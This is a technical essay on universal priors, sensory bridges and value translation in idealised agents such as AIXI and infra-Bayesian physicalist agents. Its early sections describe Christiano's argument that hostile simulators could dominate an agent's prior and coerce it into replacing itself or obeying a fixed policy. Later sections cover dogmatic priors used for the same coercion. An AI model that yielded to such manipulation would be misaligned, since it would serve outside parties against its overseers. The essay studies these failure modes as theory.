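A natural machine might not be safe even if someone found one. Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior on an ordinary machine may favour hypotheses under which hostile beings control what the agent expects. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at MIRI, explains the argument in an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

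The argument starts with how an agent like AIXI predicts its own percepts. It needs a sensory bridge, which is a set of rules that pick out one camera and map the quantum fields there to pixels. The laws of physics may be short, but these rules are long and look arbitrary.

Intelligent beings might evolve in another universe with simple laws and want to influence ours. They could work out that someone here is building a powerful agent with a universal prior, simulate what the agent will see, and write the results somewhere that is very easy to describe in terms of their own physics, such as their equivalent of electron spins. A program could then predict the agent's percepts by running the simple universe and reading those spins. Its sensory bridge would be much shorter than the one needed for ordinary physics. If this makes the whole program 100 bits shorter, the agent favors it over ordinary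 physics by 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1.

The beings also need a way to exploit these odds. As long as their predictions are correct, no evidence counts against them. Whenever they choose, they can change the simulation so that something wonderful happens if the agent replaces itself with a program they designed, and something terrible happens if it doesn't. The agent will discover the deception only when it is too late. Filan adds a version in which the simulators threaten the agent with disaster if it ever departs from a particular policy. Kosoy agrees that this makes the problem worse for an agent that chooses actions, because it never finds out whether the threat was real.

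Filan's version is very close to the dogmatic prior, except that nobody has tampered with the machine. With only the two hypotheses and odds of 2^100 to 1, the expected reward for departing from the policy is at most about 10^(−30), so the agent would follow the policy for almost any expected reward from doing so.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the hostile program is shorter. That program has to specify the other universe and the place where its inhabitants write their results. If they target a billion agents, it also needs about 30 bits to pick out this agent. Easy places to write are scarce, and many groups might compete for them. Kosoy gives the 100 bits as an illustration, not an estimate. Since K is uncomputable, nobody can settle the question by computing the two lengths. Kosoy admits that the scenario sounds absurd, but finds it more convincing the more she thinks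 about it.

One possible remedy is to penalize hypotheses for computing time as well as length. This would heavily penalize the hostile program, which has to run a universe until life evolves there and then run a simulation inside it. But simulating our own physics directly also takes a lot of computing time, and the simulators could save time by calculating only what the agent will see.

Another remedy is to penalise long sensory bridges less heavily, for example by giving them a generous length allowance as long as they are quick to compute. This would remove the hostile program's main advantage. The danger, as with free bridges in Cai's case, is that a very short "physics" could run every possible program, and a bridge could then select the one whose output fits the data. The prior would have to penalise this selection at least as heavily as writing the program down directly.

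Another possible objection is that an agent whose prior overwhelmingly favours the simulation should believe in it. Kosoy answers in the AXRP interview that a person who sees the same world from a different position shouldn't reach that conclusion. Reasoners with the same prior and evidence ought to agree, but each of these agents has a prior defined from its own point of view. She conjectures that agents would agree under infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of agents that don't privilege their own viewpoint.

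It is not known whether hostile programs dominate the universal prior. But the argument that they do is strong enough to undermine the claim that only perverse machines cause trouble, because it does not depend on an odd choice of machine.

### Could a hostile program win as a bridge?

The scenario works because the simulators offer a short explanation of a large amount of data. A bridge that translates values between world models has no such data to explain, so a hostile bridge gains no advantage from correct predictions.

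Hostile bridges exist. A program could run a simple universe, find a map its inhabitants have written from the new states to the old ones, and print it. This program might be shorter than the right bridge if the old concepts are very complicated to describe in the new model. Suppose the right bridge takes 5,000 bits and the hostile program takes 1,000. But a bridge that sends every new state to the same old state might take only 20 bits, and it would beat both. Under averaging, the hostile program would have 2^(−980) times the weight of this trivial bridge.

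A structural test would exclude the trivial bridge, but the hostile program would then compete with a program that lists all possible maps between two finite models, tests each one, and prints the first that passes. If access to the two models and the test adds nothing to a program's length, this search takes only a few lines of code, probably far fewer than a description of a universe with inhabitants. In the corridor, a search in numerical order for maps that keep the cells in order and use both old middle cells would reach 223 before 233, and so print 223. The result depends on the order of the list, but nobody has chosen that order to exploit the agent.

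The threat returns when a person teaches the agent by judging particular states, because a bridge must then predict the person's answers. Simulators could give the same answers as the person wherever she is likely to be asked, and answers that serve their own purposes everywhere else. The agent may never discover that a value is false, although it would discover a false prediction about its next percept one step later. The hostile bridge would still have to compete with one that predicts the person's answers directly, which needs no other universe if the new model already contains her.

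Simulators could also influence the agent's values through its new model. The agent learned this model by predicting percepts, and Christiano's argument applies fully to that step. If the hostile hypothesis won there, the model would describe the simulators' universe, with the corridor as a computation inside it. The simulators could make this model predict that the agent will reach the corridor's right end only if it obeys them. Even a bridge that translated the goal perfectly would then give the agent a reason to obey.

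## Can the choice of bridge be avoided, or counted as part of the agent's values?

Every remedy so far assumes that the agent needs a bridge and is meant to improve how the agent chooses one. An agent might instead do without a bridge, or treat its choice of bridge as one more thing it happens to value.

### Utility on histories

AIXI's percepts never change format, and an agent can keep this advantage without a reward signal if its utility function assigns numbers directly to histories of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter work out the mathematics of such an agent. They require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that events in the far future can change a history's utility only slightly. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent scores 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. It should take the action eventually, but waiting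 one more step always gives a higher score.

Even here, someone has to decide what a history is worth if it breaks off. Because some environments stop producing percepts, the probabilities of the next percept may total less than 1, and Wyeth and Hutter compare two readings of the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent dies, in which case the utility function needs a value for every finite history. It could instead represent ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations and uses the lowest resulting expected utility. A formula called the Choquet integral gives this minimum.

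If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation brings no further reward and so is worth the same as death. Otherwise they can favor different actions. Suppose action 1 always brings a reward of 1, while action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the history and otherwise brings a reward of 2. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. Under the pessimistic rule, every step from the break onward brings a reward of 1, the lowest possible here. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers action 2.

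The agent cannot learn from its percepts which reading is right, since a history that has ended brings no more percepts. Wyeth and Hutter find that the pessimistic value has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate it from below under fairly mild conditions. But they admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism.

The definition still uses the universal mixture, so Leike and Hutter's bad priors are still a threat. Under the indifference prior, the agent's first m actions have no effect on its percepts. If its utility function depends only on percepts, it has no reason to prefer any of these actions. An agent that values some actions for their own sake still prefers them, because the prior doesn't change which action it took.

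The pessimistic rule makes a dogmatic prior easier to build. The threatening environment can stop producing percepts when the agent departs from the chosen policy, so it no longer needs a hell. The rule then fills in the worst continuation for whatever the agent values. If that continuation is worth 0 and utilities never exceed 1, Leike and Hutter's proof works as before.

De Blanc objected that percepts are only a proxy for what people care about. An agent that values the reading "right end" would turn on the switch that makes its sensor give that reading in every cell. A utility function on whole histories can do better, because a history also records the agent's moves. For example, once the agent has visited both ends of the old corridor, it can recognise old cell 2 as the cell one step from the left end, or two steps from the right end.

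In the four-cell corridor these two formulas always agree. In the five-cell corridor, counting from the left picks out new cell 2, and counting from the right picks out new cell 3. An agent that walks back and forth between new cells 1 and 2 scores at every second step if it counts from the left, and never if it counts from the right. A programmer who writes down either formula has chosen a bridge, possibly without knowing there was a choice. If the agent weighs the two formulas by length, which one gets more weight again depends on the reference machine.

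### Is the machine part of the agent's values?

In the 2015 discussion of utility functions for all possible universes, Squark took a different view of the machine's arbitrariness, holding that there is no canonical universal prior and that an agent's choice of prior is as arbitrary as its choice of utility function. One can then say that only the product of the prior and the utility function has meaning.

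Suppose an agent gives two universes weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and values an outcome at 1/2 in the first and 1 in the second. Weight times utility is 1/3 in each universe. A second agent with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and utilities of 1 and 1/2 gets the same products. If the two agents' products match for every outcome, they always make the same choices. Changing the machine that sets the weights while keeping the utilities therefore has the same effect as changing the utilities while keeping the machine. But Squark added that a computable utility function can't cancel the extra weight that universal priors give to places with short descriptions.

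The idea fits bridges rather well. Evidence changes the weights of environments, so they behave like beliefs, but the weights of bridges stay fixed, as tastes might. On machine A, new cell 3 was worth 2/3 as much as new cell 2, and nothing in the agent's behaviour shows whether it is unsure what new cell 3 is or just likes it less.

Another participant doubted that simplicity should decide how much an agent cares about something. In a universe that lasts forever, the standard weights strongly favour moments with short descriptions. The moment 10^100 seconds after the beginning takes only a few bits to specify, while a typical moment of similar age takes about 332 bits, and the participant asked why an agent should care so much more about the first. Squark replied that without a penalty for remote places, Boltzmann brains, minds that form in random fluctuations, would dominate an agent's utility.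 The other participant agreed that some penalty was necessary but saw no strong argument for this one. They suggested that a complexity measure may only limit how much a finite being can care about a place.

There is such a limit. If a c-bit program computes an agent's weights and they total at most 1, the weight of a place with complexity K is at most about 2^(c−K). So the agent can't give a large weight to a place that takes a long program to pick out. But it can always give a smaller weight than the limit allows. For example, it can stay within the limit and treat the first 10^100 seconds equally by giving each a weight of 10^(−100). In the corridor, where every bridge has a short description, the limit excludes hardly anything. It allows equal weights for 223 and 233, but also a weight of 99% for 332.

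If the machine is part of the agent's values, then an agent with 99% of its weight on 332 has unusual values but no false belief. To call its translation a mistake, we need a standard outside its present weights. One such standard is what the designer meant when she wrote the old utility function, which may differ from what the agent is pursuing. She can correct the agent if it lets a person's answers change the weights of its bridges, because it is then treating those weights as beliefs about what she meant. An agent that regards the weights as its final values has no reason to change them in response to her answers.

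A bridge can also be judged by the agent's own earlier standards. On the relabelling machine, an agent that wants to be at the right end loses all its preferences if it replaces its model with an exact copy. This looks like a mistake by those standards, because the agent has learned nothing about the world. One could reply that the agent had always valued the right end only until its next change of model, but that kind of reply would excuse any behaviour.

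So the view is consistent, but it doesn't help a designer much, because she still has to choose a machine. If the machine is part of the agent's values, she has to choose it as carefully as she chooses the utility function.

### Asking which computations the world runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is meant to remove the map from physical states to values. They considered giving each physical hypothesis its own map to the states the agent cares about, but rejected this because such a map is a bridge rule and has the usual faults. For example, the smallest particles in a hostile hypothesis could carry a picture of another world, which a short map could find. Kosoy and Appel attach values to computations instead. An agent that wants diamonds would care whether the world runs computations that simulate the physics of diamonds.

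A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics and computation. Let Φ be the set of worlds that some physical theory allows, and let Γ be the set of conceivable answers to a fixed list of computations. In an example from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which develops the theory further, one element of Γ gives 63 as the answer to 7 × 9 and another gives 42.

A procedure called the bridge transform works out which computations a world runs. It takes each pair of an answer list y and a physical world x and adds a set α, which contains y and any other answer lists that the physical facts leave open. If every list in α gives 63 as the answer to 7 × 9, that computation counts as running. If the lists give different answers, it doesn't, because nothing in the world depends on which answer is correct. The agent tries to keep its loss low, and this loss depends only on y and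 α. Because the loss doesn't depend on x, two agents with quite different theories of physics can have the same loss function.

The transform accepts a probability distribution over triples (y, α, x) if y is always in α and the distribution passes a test. The test applies a rule s, which replaces answer lists with other answer lists, to y, discards the cases in which the new list is outside α, and then ignores α. The result must agree with the original hypothesis for every such rule s. This ensures that the answer lists in α are interchangeable as far as physics is concerned.

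Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. A lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions for the lamp overlap by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability the transform allows for the program not running.

The agent's ignorance about the output has to be complete, because the transform fails for an ordinary Bayesian agent. Suppose such an agent gives each output a probability of 1/2 and believes that nothing physical depends on the program. Let m be the probability that α contains both outputs, and let a₀ and a₁ be the probabilities that it contains only 0 or only 1, so that m + a₀ + a₁ = 1. A rule that replaces every output with 1 gives output 1 a probability of m + a₁, which must not exceed the 1/2 in the hypothesis. Similarly, replacing every output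 with 0 gives m + a₀ ≤ 1/2. Adding the two inequalities gives 2m + a₀ + a₁ ≤ 1, so m must be zero, and the program counts as running even though, by assumption, nothing physical depends on it.

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses avoid this result by using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set of all distributions over the program's outputs represents complete ignorance about the program. Both replacements then agree with the hypothesis, and m can be as high as 1. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected loss over the set.

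### The corridor without a bridge

Kosoy and Appel also explain how to use a loss function that depends on the hidden states of an old model. They treat the old model's transition rule as a program. A history of old states counts as real if its sensor readings match the ones the agent receives and the world runs the transition rule at every step. The agent uses the real history with the lowest loss and assumes the worst about anything after that history ends.

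No published work seems to apply this definition to de Blanc's corridor, where it gives an awkward result. Suppose the agent already knows every output of the old transition rule, so the rule counts as running. The agent starts at the left end and wants to be at the right end. After three moves to the right, the old rule puts it in old cell 4, but its sensor reads "neither" instead of "right end". The history of old states therefore ends before the third move is complete, and the agent assumes the worst about everything that follows. Walking on to new cell 5 gains it nothing, so it has no reason to cross the corridor.

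The definition works better if a move in the old model can fail and leave the agent where it is. A history of old states with one failed move in the middle then fits the whole walk, and the agent can score at the right end. But suppose the goal is to be in old cell 2. The agent can step from the left end into old cell 2 and interpret every later move as a failure. This history fits any walk among the middle cells and has the lowest loss, so the agent values new cells 2, 3 and 4 equally, just as it would under bridge 222, which De Blanc's sum rules out. The agent has in effect chosen the translation most favorable to its goal, like the optimist who adopts whichever bridge lets it expect the most value. None of its later readings will give it a reason to change that choice.

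### The price of physicalism

The preference for the lowest-loss history satisfies a general constraint that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make an outcome worse. The principle holds because the bridge transform can establish that a world runs a computation but never that it doesn't, since a closer look might always reveal some trace of the answer. If an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room, having neither must be the worst outcome and having both the best. The principle also implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating a separate extra world can never be bad, however miserable its inhabitants are.

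Most people's preferences are not like this, and Kosoy regards the conflict as the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel suggest several possible answers. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, or the formalism may be wrong. An agent might rank death above the worst possible outcome because it can't rule out some kind of afterlife. Or perhaps people should accept the strange consequences.

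*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the constraint by changing the transform. The new version starts from the distributions with the largest sets α, in which the world runs as few computations as the hypothesis permits. An agent can then consider some worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel had already thought of a similar repair, but they expected it to interfere with learning because keeping only the largest sets breaks a guarantee of the original transform. Under that transform, a more detailed theory of physics never leaves the agent less certain about which computations run.

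### Can a physicalist prior be dogmatic?

A physicalist agent still needs a prior over hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel list finding a natural one as an open problem. A policy's loss is the weighted sum of its losses under each hypothesis, so a designer can shift weight between hypotheses as the mixing lemma describes. Kosoy and Appel also prove that if an agent has a finite lifetime and cares only about its own history, an ordinary environment has a physicalist version that gives each policy the same loss as the original.

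Together these facts bring back the dogmatic prior. Suppose the prior gives 99% of its weight to the physicalist version of an environment that punishes any departure from a policy π. Suppose also that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that departing at the first step leads to a loss of 1 in this environment. The overall loss from departing is then at least 0.99. The overall loss from following π is at most 0.99L + 0.01, where L is its loss in the same environment, so the agent follows π as long as L is below about 0.99.

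This dogma would need a long program on an ordinary machine, because the physicalist version of the environment has to include the agent's own source code. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives a similar example, the hypothesis that a physical constant doubles as soon as every pixel in the agent's camera shows the same colour. AIXI needs few extra bits for this, since its hypotheses are about its percepts, but a physicalist has to describe the camera in terms of fundamental physics. Physicalism also helps against the hostile simulators, whose hypotheses lose a large advantage because honest ones no longer have to include a long sensory bridge. On a strange enough machine, however, even a hypothesis that includes the agent's source code can have a very short program.

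The theory also doesn't remove the choice of what to value. Before asking whether the world runs the physics of diamonds, somebody has to choose that physics, and could define diamond in classical or quantum terms. Kosoy and Appel point out that such definitions may be equivalent in our universe but differ in others, and they treat the choice as a matter of definition. Similarly, the two formulas for old cell 2 were equivalent in the shorter corridor but differed in the longer one.

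### Deciding without updating

Updateless decision theory tries to do without sensory bridges. The agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output for a certain input. Facts about procedures have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, implies that a correctly working computer searching for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n above 2 will never find any, wherever it is and whatever it is made of. Similarly, a fact about the agent's decision procedure has consequences wherever something carries out that procedure. In a LessWrong exchange about Bensinger's bridge hypotheses, a supporter of this approach concluded that agents don't need special hypotheses to connect their experiences with the world.

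Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that this might be part of a solution. The version he was using chose among maps from sensory inputs to actions, so it assumed a fixed format for the inputs. Choosing one such map ought to settle what an equivalent agent with differently encoded senses would do, which would remove some of the freedom in the bridge. But nobody had a system of mathematical reasoning that could draw this conclusion. The theory also left open which prior over universes to use and how to find the processes in a universe that count as the agent. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform is an attempt to answer the second question.

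None of this gives an agent a way to translate its values. An updateless agent could know the location of every copy of itself in the five-cell corridor and still not know what new cell 3 is worth. Squark's glider-maximising agent was updateless and still needed an encoding.

Giving up updates doesn't protect an agent from a dogmatic prior either. As Wyeth and Hutter note, a policy that is best at the start stays best from then on, except after histories that had zero probability. So if an updateless agent has AIXI's dogmatic prior and influences the world only through its own actions, it will choose a policy as obedient as AIXI's.

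### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use hypotheses about whole universes. Unlike AIXI's environments, these hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent's own choices become evidence about the rest of the universe. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same agent each decide whether to cooperate. An embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. A simplicity prior encourages this expectation, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

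How much the prior encourages cooperation depends on the machine. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. If p is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above 5/7. An agent with odds of 5 to 1 that the other player is similar will cooperate. If a change of machine lowers those odds by two bits, a factor of four, they become 5 to 4 and the agent defects. If the two players meet only once, the agent can't use experience with the other player to correct its odds.

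Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct design of this kind, an agent called joint AIXI that uses one universal mixture for both actions and percepts. Even in an environment where each percept just repeats the agent's last action, there are sequences of actions for which the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts shrinks towards zero, while for ordinary AIXI it stays above a fixed positive value. The failure comes from the probability that the mixture leaves unassigned. If the agent rescales its predictions so that they total 1, it learns any deterministic environment that never ends. The proof of failure assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence itself.

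An agent that predicts its own actions can also strengthen a dogma by obeying it, because it treats its obedience as evidence. Suppose that under one of joint AIXI's hypotheses, the agent has a 0.9 chance of following π at each step and goes to hell if it departs. Under a rival hypothesis, the chance is 0.5 and there is no hell. Both predict the same percepts while the agent obeys. Ten obedient steps multiply the odds in favour of the hell hypothesis by 1.8^10, or about 357. When the agent considers departing, it counts that action as evidence too, which divides the odds by 5. The odds are still about 71 times higher than at the start, whereas AIXI's would not have changed.

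A more sophisticated design adds a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that lets the agent's hypotheses include universes containing agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses one to ensure that the hypotheses include the true universe, so that the agent's predictions converge to the truth. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective oracles, although an agent that uses one still has unlimited computing power. But both papers treat reward as part of the percept, so their agents never have to translate a utility function, and de Blanc's objection to reward signals applies to them as much as to AIXI.
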